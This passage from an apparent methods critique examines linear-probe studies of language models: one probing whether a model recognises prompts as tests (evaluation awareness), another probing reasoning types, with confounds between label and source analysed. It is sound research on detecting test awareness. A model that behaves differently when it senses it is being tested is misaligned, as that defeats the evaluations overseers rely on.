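| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe classified almost every reformatted user request as a test. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect. So this probe detected the layout rather than the purpose of the prompt. This problem was not visible from its near-perfect accuracy on the original two groups.

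The second row is weaker evidence that better training fixes the fault. Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned to recognise the context, but the held-out prompts came from the same four groups as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognise each group separately. The probe classified all the opening lines from dialogues as tests, though such lines may contain no sign that they belong to a test, which suggests that it recognised their source. Testing on a fifth source would help to distinguish these explanations. Devbunova does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness, and notes that the study covers one model and only linear probes.

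Label and source overlap even more closely in a study of reasoning types. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 750 tasks, 250 from each of three datasets. One dataset represented deduction (applying rules), another induction (generalising from patterns) and the third abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source dataset was necessarily just as accurate, because each type came from only one dataset. Both probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

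The researchers then used regression to remove the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response from the hidden states. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format. The test can't establish this, because removing the dataset also removes the label when the two match exactly. A linear probe would then fall to about chance even if the hidden states represented different types of reasoning.

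Another of the paper's checks appears to have failed. The abduction tasks had two answer options and the others had four, so a classifier using only the number of options could get two thirds of the tasks right, but the paper reports 33.3% for such a classifier.

A separate experiment pushed the hidden states from one reasoning type towards another. This recovered 40.0% accuracy, against an average of 31.7% for random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well (*p* = 0.286), so the result is not clear evidence that the model uses the direction to select a type of reasoning, though a test with only 20 random directions is coarse.

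Sahoo and colleagues' design shows that 100% accuracy is not evidence of separate reasoning types when each type has its own dataset. To test whether the hidden states contain such types, a study would need tasks of all three types in the same format, or at least several datasets per type, with some held out for testing.
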